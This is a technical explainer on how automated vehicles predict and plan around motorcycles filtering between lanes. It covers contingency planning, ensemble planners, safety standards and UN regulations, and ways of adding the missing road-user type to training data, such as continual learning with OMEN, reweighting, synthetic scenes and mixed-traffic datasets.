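The comparison may be unfair to APE. Zong and colleagues also report the score with the confidence penalty. For APE, this score equals the final error, which suggests that they scored it on a single path with a probability of 100%. The other models could output six paths, and only the closest counted. This difference probably explains part of the gap, so the result is only weak evidence that the switch itself failed.

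A car can also use both kinds of forecast at once. *SanDRA* uses the most likely path of the vehicle ahead to check whether the car is keeping a safe distance, and that vehicle's reachable set to rule out collisions. A wrong intention prediction for a motorcycle could still make the car drive awkwardly, but the collision check would still include the motorcycle's reachable set.

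## Driving around a road user whose intention is unknown

Even with a fallback forecast of where a motorcycle might go, the planner still has to choose how the car will move. If it treats the rider's intention as unknown, it needs a movement that works for anything the rider is likely to do next.

Suppose an automated car in a traffic jam is moving at 10 km/h and needs to change to the lane on its left. A two-wheeler that the car's perception system has labelled "unknown" is travelling along the line between the two lanes at 30 km/h, 15 metres behind the car's rear bumper. With the lane and vehicle widths used earlier, the rider can pass the car with about 45 centimetres to spare.

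### Movements that suit every plausible intention

If the car starts to change lane now, at a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s, it enters the rider's path after half a second and leaves it after 3.4 seconds. A rider who keeps a steady speed reaches the car's rear bumper after 2.7 seconds, while the car is still in the way. With a reaction time of one second, the rider would have to brake at about 1.4 m/s² to avoid a crash. An alert rider can easily brake that hard, but avoiding the crash would depend on the rider noticing the lane change.

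The table compares this with two other options.

| What the rider intends | Car changes lane now | Car stays in its lane | Car brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep riding between the lanes | Crash unless the rider brakes | Rider passes | Rider passes |
| Move into the lane the car wants | Both head for the same space | No conflict | No conflict |
| Pull in behind the car | No conflict if the rider has slowed | No conflict | Rider may hit the car |
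| Pass, then cut in ahead of the car | Crash unless the rider brakes | Safe if there is room ahead | Rider passes |

Staying in the lane is the only option that works in all four cases, provided the car slows early enough to leave room ahead. Dropping from 10 to 8 km/h for four seconds adds 2.2 metres to the gap in front, about the length of a motorcycle. Some movements would still cause a collision, such as a rider swerving straight into the side of the car.

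The car could also move away from the line. Shifting 30 centimetres to the right would widen the rider's gap from 45 to 75 centimetres, but it would leave a second rider on the car's right with only 15. The shift is therefore safe only if the car's sensors can confirm that nobody is coming up on that side.

Delaying the lane change adds about four seconds to the trip, so the planner needs only a rough estimate of how likely each intention is. If we treat a crash as being as bad as a million seconds of delay (about 12 days), waiting is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk of a crash by more than four in a million. Hard braking is a more difficult choice because it can also cause a crash.

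### Keeping an escape manoeuvre available

The car can prepare to change lane without committing to it. In contingency planning, the planner computes one opening movement that suits all the plausible intentions and a separate continuation for each. Here, the opening is to signal and stay in the lane. If the rider keeps coming, the car waits for them to pass. If the rider slows to the speed of the traffic and stays back, the car can start to move over.

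Once the car is moving sideways, it can avoid the rider by returning to the centre of its lane, but only until it reaches the rider's path. It covers the 45 centimetres to that path in half a second at 0.9 m/s and in a second and a half at 0.3 m/s, so starting slowly gives the planner time for another check.

The escape manoeuvre also has to be safe. In the 2017 San Francisco crash, the Cruise car was returning to the centre of its lane after abandoning a lane change when it and the motorcycle touched. A planner should therefore check the space the car would return to as carefully as the space it would enter.

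### Planning with models that disagree

Some planners are themselves learned models, trained to imitate a skilled driver. An early attempt to make them cautious in unfamiliar situations came from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains an ensemble of models on the same driving data. Model $k$ gives each plan $y$ a likelihood $q_k(y \mid x)$, which estimates how likely the skilled driver would be to follow that plan in scene $x$. The worst-case version of RIP then chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest:

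$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

Another version adds up the scores instead. These made-up scores for the lane change show how the two can differ:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane now | −1 | −1 | −6 | −8 | −6 |
| Wait | −3 | −3 | −3 | −9 | −3 |

Model 1 alone would change lanes, and so would the version that uses the sum. The worst-case version waits because one model scores the lane change very badly. Its drawback is that a single poor model can rule out a good plan. Filos and colleagues mention softer rules, such as one based on a low quantile of the scores.

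RIP was tested in a driving simulator, on routes with features missing from the simulated town where its models were trained. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without breaking a traffic rule or crashing. DIM (deep imitative model) is an earlier planner that uses a single model.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 74% | 70% | 20% |
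| RIP, summed scores | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| RIP, worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Both versions of RIP did better than DIM on all three, but even the better one failed on more than half of the roundabout runs. Evidently, choosing cautiously among plans can't make up for models that haven't learned to drive through a roundabout.

The success rate reflects safety and, to some extent, usefulness, because a car that never moved would fail every run. But it doesn't measure delay, so a car that waited a minute before each manoeuvre could score as well as one that waited four seconds.

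The experiment changed the road layout but not the types of road user. Models that were all trained without motorcycles could make the same mistake, as with ensembles of predictors, and the worst-case rule helps only if at least one model gives the dangerous plan a poor score.

### Asking a person for help

When the models disagree strongly, the car can hand over control instead of choosing a plan itself. Filos and colleagues measure the disagreement by the variance of the models' scores for the chosen plan. In simulated runs that ended in a crash, this variance was a useful warning sign four seconds before the crash. An extended version of RIP hands control to an expert whenever the variance passes a threshold. The simulator's autopilot was the expert in these tests, so the results don't show how quickly or how well a person would respond.

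A driverless car would have to ask a remote assistant for help, who could look at the camera images and suggest or approve a plan. In the lane-change scene, the rider needs 2.7 seconds to reach the car and about 1.2 seconds to pass it. If the assistant took ten seconds to understand the scene and answer, the rider would already have passed the car.

Remote advice is more useful when the car is stuck, for example behind a stationary vehicle it can't identify. A remote assistant might see that the vehicle is a parked auto-rickshaw and approve a path around it. The car still needs something safe to do until the answer arrives, and then it must check that the path is clear, because the traffic may have changed since it sent the images.

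### The costs of caution

#### Waiting for a gap

Waiting for one rider takes a few seconds, but waiting for a steady stream of them can take minutes. Suppose riders arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and the car changes lane only when it finds a gap of at least $T$ seconds between them. If no rider makes way, the average wait is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda T} - \lambda T - 1}{\lambda}$$

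In the scene, the car needs a gap of about 4.6 seconds: 1.2 for one rider to get past and 3.4 to cross the path of the next. With one rider every five seconds on average, the wait grows quickly as the car demands more room:

| Gap the car demands | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 4 minutes |

Real waits would often be shorter because some riders slow down for a signalling car. But a planner that adds a large margin for every road user whose intention is unknown could still miss its exit in a city with many motorcycles.

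#### Braking and false alarms

Hard braking moves the danger to whoever is behind. At 9 km/h, a typical two-wheeler in the Chennai traffic would be only 1.2 metres behind. If a car at that speed brakes at 5 m/s², it stops within about 0.6 metres. A rider with a one-second reaction time travels 2.5 metres before starting to brake, so the rider must swerve to avoid hitting the car. If the car brakes at 1 m/s², it stops within about 3.1 metres, and the rider can stop in time by braking at about 1.7 m/s².

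Current detectors raise false alarms so often that a car that braked hard for every road user they flagged would be unusable, and dangerous to follow. Leaving more room or delaying a lane change has little downside when the alarm is false.

#### Stopping

As a last resort, an automated system that can't continue performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which normally ends with the car at a standstill. In a traffic jam this mostly causes delay. On a fast road, a driver approaching at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop behind the stationary car. A bend or a lorry may hide the car until the driver is closer than that.

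It is often safer to leave the lane before stopping. Level 3 automated systems drive themselves but rely on a person to take over on request. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, requires these systems to be able to change lane while stopping if that person fails to respond, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The standard takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027.

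A car that can't tell what a rider between the lanes will do may not be able to change lanes safely, even to reach the hard shoulder. It would do better to slow down gently in its lane, let the rider pass and then move over, unless a fault forces it to stop at once.

### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an industry standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. For example, a predictor may mistake a motorcycle filtering between lanes of traffic for one changing lanes, even though nothing in the car has broken. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

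Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how the 2019 version of ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The aim is to enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3. Developers can't list every unknown hazard, so the standard focuses on evidence that such hazards are rare and on ways to learn from them when they occur.

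"Unknown" here usually means unknown to the engineers, but Madala and Do argue that engineers should also consider what is unknown to the car and to each of its learned models. For example, engineers know that motorcycles filter through traffic, so the scenario belongs in area 2 and they can test for it, but it is entirely unknown to a predictor trained only on cars. A team that lists only its own unknowns could easily miss this gap.

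### Motorcycle targets in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while a driver stays available to take over. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The amended text, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, defines a "powered two-wheeler target" as a motorcycle with its rider. The target can be a purpose-built test device or a production motorcycle with an engine of up to 600 cm³.

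The main track tests that use it are:

| Test | What the motorcycle does | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Field of view | Stands ahead or approaches from the side; also from behind if the system can change lane | Detect it |
| Blocked lane | Stands still in the car's lane | Avoid a collision |
| Following | Rides ahead, then brakes at 6 m/s² or more | Avoid a collision |
| Cut-in | Moves into the car's lane | Avoid a collision if one is avoidable |
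| Lane change | Approaches from behind | Judge whether it is safe to start |

The field-of-view test measures detection, and the others measure how the car responds. None measures what the car predicted the rider would do. A car could pass the cut-in test without predicting the move, by braking once the motorcycle has started to move into the car's lane.

The lane-change test is the closest to the traffic-jam scene, but it doesn't require the motorcycle to ride between the lanes. If the motorcycle approaches at a steady speed in the next lane, the car could pass the test with a constant-velocity forecast. A test of intention prediction would need riders who begin with the same sideways drift, then ride along the lane line in some runs and change lanes in others. The testers would record the car's predicted probabilities during the drift and check whether the probability of a lane change was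 already high.

The tests of following and cut-ins require a motorcycle only if suitable standardised targets are available. ISO 19206-5, published since then, specifies the size, shape and reflective properties of such targets (ISO, 2025). It is meant for assessing "detection and activation performance", so it too concerns whether a system detects a motorcycle and reacts.

When it reviews the paperwork, the approval authority must inspect how the manufacturer has dealt with several kinds of hazard, including a "lack of understanding of the reaction" of other road users. This could cover a predictor that misjudges what riders will do, but the authority only spot-checks selected hazards, so it might not examine this one.

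The regulation also limits overcaution. In track tests, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. On public roads, assessors check that it doesn't brake for no reason and that it cooperates reasonably when merging in dense traffic. An amendment that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted in June 2025 allows regular lane changes only on roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025).

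### The newer UN rules for automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the same forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties.

One is a draft UN regulation, No. 185, which was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object.

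The other is a global technical regulation under a treaty that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to adopt the regulation into its own law.

Both texts rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe an emphasis on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The records also mention a table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviours in the draft regulation, but don't show whether powered two-wheelers are in the table or are named as test targets.

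A safety case could cover prediction more thoroughly than a track test. A manufacturer could report how often its predictor wrongly predicts what filtering riders will do and show that the planner still keeps them safe. But if neither the manufacturer nor the authority considers motorcycles, there may be no fixed motorcycle test to reveal the omission.

The draft regulation also restricts unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the UK proposed guidance in April 2026 that would clarify that normal interactions, such as waiting at an unprotected turn, do not break this rule. Waiting four seconds for a rider to pass would presumably be acceptable too, but repeatedly stopping in a live lane might not be. The guidance document for both texts is not due for possible adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal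 for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

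## Adding the missing type to the training data

Fallback forecasts and careful driving help a car handle motorcycles, but its predictor will keep making the same mistakes until developers retrain it. To do that, they need labeled recordings of motorcycles and a way to add these to the training data without making predictions for cars worse.

### From the first encounter to an updated model

The first step is to log each prediction that a check flags. The car should save the sensor data, type label, track and predicted probabilities from several seconds before the flag to several seconds after it, so that the log includes what the rider did.

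One rider is not enough to train on, so developers then search the fleet's recordings for similar cases. Relying on alarms alone is slow. In the earlier example, a detector caught 19 filtering motorcycles and raised about 2,400 false alarms. At that rate, collecting 300 riders would mean reviewing roughly 38,000 clips. Once reviewers have confirmed a few riders, searching for narrow vehicles that pass slower traffic near a lane line should find more riders faster. Developers also need examples of riders who stayed in a lane or changed lanes normally. Otherwise, the predictor could learn to predict filtering for every motorcycle.

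Labelling the future path takes little work because the recording already contains it, but people usually have to check each road user's type and manoeuvre. For the MotoVerse benchmark, Paturkar and colleagues used software to detect and track the surrounding vehicles. Five annotators then corrected the tracks, which sometimes broke off or jumped to another vehicle in dense traffic. The team began with 1,068 annotated clips and discarded 119 that were ambiguous or corrupted.

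After retraining, developers should test each type of road user separately, and score filtering apart from ordinary riding. They also need a fresh test on cars, including cars recorded in the same places as the motorcycles. A modest test can miss serious errors. If the new model makes no errors on 300 independent filtering riders, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

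### Why a model retrained on motorcycles forgets cars

The quickest update is to continue training the existing model on motorcycles alone. This can ruin its predictions for cars, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same weights to predict for every type of road user, and training changes those weights to reduce the error on the examples provided. If the examples contain no cars, training does not penalise changes that make the predictions for cars worse.

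The made-up lane-change formula from earlier shows how this happens. It gives a 94% probability of a lane change to any vehicle that is 1.6 metres off-centre and moving outwards at 0.9 m/s. Suppose developers retrain it only on riders who made this movement and then filtered. Training could fit their data by raising the constant in the exponent from 4 to 10, which lowers the probability to 4%. But a car making the same movement would then also get 4%, even though it is probably changing lanes.

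Adding the vehicle's width to the input would let the formula treat motorcycles and wider vehicles differently, but only if the training data includes both. If the formula is trained only on motorcycles, changing its constant fits the data just as well as learning to use the width.

Incomplete labels can also cause models that work directly from camera images to forget cars. The new images usually contain cars as well as motorcycles, and if annotators have labelled only the motorcycles, the model learns to treat the cars as background.

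### Adding seven types one at a time

In *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting*, Schischka, Gosala and colleagues (2026) measured this forgetting and tested a way to limit it. Their model detects road users in images from six cameras and forecasts their movement over the next six seconds. They trained it on nuScenes in seven steps, adding one type of road user at a time, ordered by number of labels: car, pedestrian, truck, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle and bus.

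Each step used up to 300 recorded sequences, with labels only for the type being added. Motorcycles could appear in the images before the fifth step, but without labels. The experiment therefore tests how to add a type that was missing from the labels but may have been present in the traffic.

#### Labels from the previous model

The system, OMEN, protects against forgetting in three ways. First, the previous model labels the old types in the new recordings. When the motorcycle step begins, the model from the trailer step detects cars, pedestrians, trucks and trailers in the motorcycle sequences, and OMEN keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3. Training then uses these labels, called pseudo-labels, alongside the human labels for motorcycles.

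OMEN also needs a future path for each of these road users. It tracks the road user through the later frames of the recording and uses the positions detected there. Using the old model's forecast instead would pass on the forecast's errors.

#### Filtering by a vision-language model

The second protection removes false detections, which became more common as the model's confidence grew from step to step. Grounded SAM 2, a vision-language model, receives the names of the old types and outlines matching objects in the camera images. OMEN projects points from each 3D detection into the images and accepts the detection if more than half of the points fall inside one outline of the same type. It starts with the most confident detections, and each outline can confirm only one, so two boxes can't both count as the same car.

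The vision-language model can also miss real objects. OMEN therefore keeps an unconfirmed detection but gives it zero weight in training, so the model being trained learns neither that the object is a car nor that it is background. Detections that passed the confidence threshold in an earlier frame skip this check, because the object may be temporarily hidden.

#### The replay store

The third protection is a store of 30 old sequences with their human labels. OMEN mixes these sequences into the later part of each training step. The store stays at 30 sequences, divided equally among the types already learned, so each type has about seven when motorcycles are added and five when buses are added.

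OMEN chooses sequences in which the model's internal descriptions of the road users' motion vary most from the average. These sequences tend to show many moving vehicles. Storing 12 sequences worked almost as well as storing 30, with overall scores of 15.50 and 15.60 respectively.

#### Results by type

The scores below are forecasting mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. "Joint training" means training on all the sequences at once, with labels for every type.

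| Type, in the order added | Joint training | No protection | OMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 32.75 | 0 | 29.95 |
| Pedestrian | 25.73 | 0 | 15.82 |
| Truck | 15.15 | 0 | 11.26 |
| Trailer | 5.14 | 0 | 3.85 |
| Motorcycle | 17.81 | 0 | 13.46 |
| Bicycle | 24.19 | 0 | 19.62 |
| Bus | 18.34 | 12.39 | 15.27 |
| All types | 19.87 | 1.77 | 15.60 |

Without protection, the final model could forecast only buses, the last type it had trained on. Its overall score of 1.77 is the bus score divided by seven.

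Pseudo-labels based on the old model's forecasts raised the overall score to 11.80, and taking the paths from later frames raised it to 13.73. Adding the filter raised it to 14.60, and adding the replay store raised it to 15.60. The motorcycle score, however, fell from 11.01 to 9.75 when the paths came from later frames, then recovered with the filter and the replay store.

Adding other road-user types slightly improved the forecasts for cars, whose score rose from 28.92 after the first step to 29.95 after the last. Schischka and colleagues attribute this to interactions, since a car's movement can depend on road users that the first model had not learned to detect. However, pedestrians ended at only 61% of their joint-training score, which a developer who checked only cars would miss.

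Even joint training did poorly on two-wheelers in non-linear movement, meaning turns and other departures from a straight, steady path. For motorcycles and bicycles together, it scored 20.04 on linear movement but only 0.36 on non-linear movement. In a separate test that added the two types as a group, OMEN scored 0.17 on non-linear movement. Adding the missing type therefore does not guarantee useful forecasts of filtering or weaving.

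#### When to retrain on everything

A developer who still has the old data would do better to retrain on the old and new data together, since joint training scored higher than OMEN for every type of road user. Part of this advantage comes from using more sequences than OMEN had at each step. The gap was smaller on Argoverse 2, where OMEN had more data and forecast only three seconds ahead. OMEN scored 29.36 there, and joint training scored 30.83.

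Joint training takes more work, mainly because people must label motorcycles in the old recordings and cars in the new ones. It also takes longer to run. In a three-step version of the nuScenes experiment, retraining on all the data at each step took about 20 hours in total, compared with 12.5 for OMEN. Better forecasts in a safety-critical system are worth a few more hours of computing, but relabelling years of recordings may not be practical.

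Replay can also help when a predictor encounters new roads but the same types of road user. *H2C* (2025) describes a method that replays a small selection of old examples while a trajectory predictor learns new driving scenarios. The method reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average and did not need to be given a signal when the scenario changed.

### Why the lower collision rate is hard to interpret

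Schischka and colleagues also trained a version of the model that plans the car's own path. They measured how often the planned path would hit another road user in the recordings, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds:

| Types learned so far | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Car | 0.25% |
| + pedestrian | 0.19% |
| + truck | 0.18% |
| + trailer | 0.21% |
| + motorcycle | 0.14% |
| + bicycle | 0.15% |
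| + bus | 0.16% |
| All seven, joint training | 0.14% |

The rate fell from 0.25% after training on cars alone to 0.16% after training on all seven types, and one of the largest drops came when motorcycles were added. Each step also added more recordings and more training, so this drop may not be due only to the car recognising motorcycles. The planner learns from how the human driver steered and braked in every recording, whatever the labels are. Its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.80 to 0.66 metres over the same steps.

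To isolate the effect of labeling more types of road user, researchers would need to train a second model on the same sequences for just as long, but with labels only for cars. The table has no such comparison. The other road users also follow their recorded paths whatever the car plans, so the test doesn't show how a rider would react.

### Getting more from a few motorcycles

#### Reweighting and resampling

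If the training data has some motorcycles but not many, developers can make each one count for more. For the MOTOR dataset of rider behaviour, Paturkar and colleagues used a weighted focal loss to train models to recognise rare manoeuvres:

$$L = -\alpha_y\,(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class $y$. The weight $\alpha_y$ is larger for rare classes, and $\gamma$ controls how much the loss shrinks for examples the model already gets right. If $\gamma$ is 2, the middle factor is 0.01 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and 0.49 when $p_y$ is 0.3.

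The best model reached 52.9% accuracy across 11 classes. The team left out a twelfth, near collisions, because it had too few examples even for this method. They did not report results without the weighting, so its benefit is unknown.

Resampling has a similar effect by showing rare examples to the model more often, but the model may then memorise the details of a few scenes. In *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) found that resampling improved forecasts on the hardest cases but made forecasts slightly worse overall.

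#### Synthetic variants

The GALTraj method generates new versions of hard scenes. It first trains the predictor for two-thirds of the usual time. In each later round, it selects the scenes where the predictor's error is large and passes them to a diffusion-based traffic simulator, which creates new paths by gradually removing noise.

The simulator keeps the hard-to-predict road user close to its recorded path, gives road users interacting with it somewhat more freedom, and lets the rest move freely as long as they stay on the road and don't collide. The predictor therefore trains on the same difficult manoeuvre in different traffic.

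This table gives errors in metres on Waymo's motion data. The first column is the average error along the path for the hardest 1% of cases, and the second is the error at the end of the path for all cases.

| Training | Hardest 1% | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.81 | 0.654 |
| Resampling | 4.30 | 0.668 |
| Generated scenes, no special guidance | 4.56 | 0.612 |
| GALTraj | 3.43 | 0.558 |

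GALTraj was best on both measures, and the weak result for unguided generation suggests that the choice of what to vary matters. But the hard cases were unusual situations such as U-turns, not unusual types of vehicle. A simulator that has learned only from cars may produce drivers who respond to a filtering motorcycle as they would to a car, and training on more of its synthetic scenes would then reinforce that mistake.

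#### Meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a model to adapt to something new from a few examples. In MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a common version, an inner loop makes a small update for one task, and an outer loop adjusts the model so that such updates work well.

*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a memory of typical movement patterns. Its system, SAML, scores how unusual a movement is based on features such as sudden speed changes, sharp curves and closeness to a collision, and uses the score to give rare patterns more influence.

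On the 1% of nuScenes cases that each predictor handled worst, SAML's final error was 14.72 metres, against 18.47 for the next best predictor. With half the training data, SAML's error rose to 19.33 metres, which was still lower than the 21.69 of a fully trained MTR. This suggests that SAML needs less data, but it doesn't show how many motorcycle examples would be enough, because the experiment did not hold out a vehicle type and add it later.

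Two of SAML's failures resemble the problem with a rider drifting towards the line. In one, SAML predicted that a car would go forward, but it unexpectedly reversed. In the other, a car was angled as if to reverse into a parking space, so SAML predicted that it would reverse, but it moved forward. Rao and colleagues conclude that the system can detect that a situation is rare and still misjudge what the driver intends.

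### Recording where two-wheelers are common

Developers can avoid much of the shortage by recording in places with many motorcycles. Chandra, Bhattacharya and colleagues introduced an early example, the TRAF dataset, in *TraPHic* (2018). It has 50 videos of dense traffic in Asian cities, with an average of 6.4 motorcycles and scooters, 3.6 cars and 3.1 rickshaws per frame.

Chandra and colleagues tested older predictors on TRAF before and after training on it. The error after five seconds fell from 8.01 to 3.35 metres for a predictor designed for motorway traffic, but rose slightly, from 4.56 to 4.79 metres, for one designed for pedestrians. The results don't separate two-wheelers from other road users, and TRAF also differs from the earlier training data in its cameras and roads.

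Newer datasets use drone video, which can show riders that larger vehicles would hide from a street-level camera. *Microscopic Vehicle Trajectory Datasets from UAV-collected Video for Heterogeneous, Area-Based Urban Traffic* (Ali, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents six sets of tracks from Delhi and Noida. Motorised two-wheelers make up 31 to 45% of the traffic and three-wheelers 10 to 15%, so the data could help with auto-rickshaws too. The tracks include each vehicle's length, width and sideways acceleration. All six sites are between junctions, so the data contain little information about how riders turn at junctions.

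*HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset from Taiwan that mainly covers junctions. It has more than 65,000 tracks from six sites, and scooters outnumber cars and other larger vehicles. The riders filter, split lanes and make hook turns, in which they cross the junction and then set off in the new direction from the far side. A predictor that had never trained on hook turns would probably predict that a rider starting one was going straight on.

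Chen and colleagues also tested how well training on one dataset carries over to another. The table gives their results for MTR, using the score with the confidence penalty, where lower is better:

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo | Tested on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.95 | 10.43 | 6.76 |
| Waymo | 4.01 | 2.28 | 6.71 |
| HetroD | 21.39 | 26.49 | 0.44 |

Replacing the old data with drone recordings from Taiwan would be a mistake. Chen and colleagues think the difference in viewpoint explains much of the gap, because drones record complete tracks while a car's sensors often lose sight of other vehicles. The score of 0.44 also overstates performance at new sites, because the training and test tracks came from the same places. At sites missing from the training data, the score worsened to 1.17.

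These tests did not train a model on drone and car recordings together. However, Feng and colleagues found that combining datasets recorded from cars did not reduce accuracy on any of them. A sensible plan is therefore to add mixed-traffic data to the existing set, then include some motorcycles recorded with the car's own sensors in the city where it will drive. MotoVerse's large gains from fine-tuning on 566 clips suggest that even a small local set may help a lot.

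### Methods that need no motorcycle examples

Reweighting, resampling, GALTraj, SAML and OMEN all need recorded motorcycles. If the data has none, there are no motorcycle examples to weight more heavily, and GALTraj has no rider to vary. OMEN also needs human labels for each new type. It treats types it has not trained on as background, so it would give no forecast for a motorcycle before the fifth step.

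Schischka and colleagues ran a "zero-shot" test of the model on recordings from their own car in a different country. The place and camera were new, but the road users in their examples were familiar types.

They came closer to forecasting new types without examples when they trained the forecasting part of the model on cars and then froze it. The detector still learned new types from labels, but the forecasts relied on what the model had learned from cars. This worked reasonably for trucks, which move much like cars, but less well for pedestrians, which scored 10.83, compared with 15.82 when the forecasting part kept learning. A developer who adds motorcycles only to the detector would likewise be relying on forecasts learned from other types of road user.

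Constant-velocity prediction and reachable sets don't need recordings of motorcycles, but they don't estimate what the rider intends. Developers could also write rules for simulated riders, using published figures for width, speed and following distance. The predictor would then learn the developers' assumptions about riding, and the developers would still need to check those assumptions against real riders.

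### Whether filtering needs its own manoeuvre class

New recordings do not by themselves change the list of manoeuvres, and even datasets made for two-wheelers often use a list designed for cars. *ICPR 2024 Competition on Rider Intention Prediction* (2025) uses six classes: left turn, right turn, left lane change, right lane change, straight, and slow or stop. MotoVerse adds only the U-turn, while MOTOR includes weaving.

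A trajectory predictor with unnamed modes needs only enough recordings of filtering (riding between lanes of traffic) to learn it, but an intention predictor with fixed classes has to assign it to one of them. Deo and Trivedi's rule would label many filtering riders as changing lanes, while highD's definition would leave them under "keep lane", together with riders in the middle of a lane. A planner that receives only the name of the manoeuvre can't determine whether the space beside the lane line is free.

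A separate class for filtering is worth adding if the planner will use it, for example to stop the car from moving towards the lane line. Filtering is also easier to define than weaving. Annotators could apply the label to a rider who stays within half a metre of a lane line for at least three seconds while passing slower vehicles, and start it when the rider begins to move towards the line. Because they can see the whole recording, they can label that first drift correctly even though its purpose was unclear at the time. The predictor can then learn how often such a drift leads to filtering and how often to a lane change.

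The new class changes the predictions for every road user, because the softmax now divides the probability among four options. In the first softmax example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 gave "keep lane" 84%. If "filter" also scores 2, "keep lane" drops to 46%. That may be right for a motorcycle, but a car can't fit between the lanes, so the retrained model must learn to give "filter" a very low score for cars. Developers should check these scores on ordinary car traffic before releasing the update.
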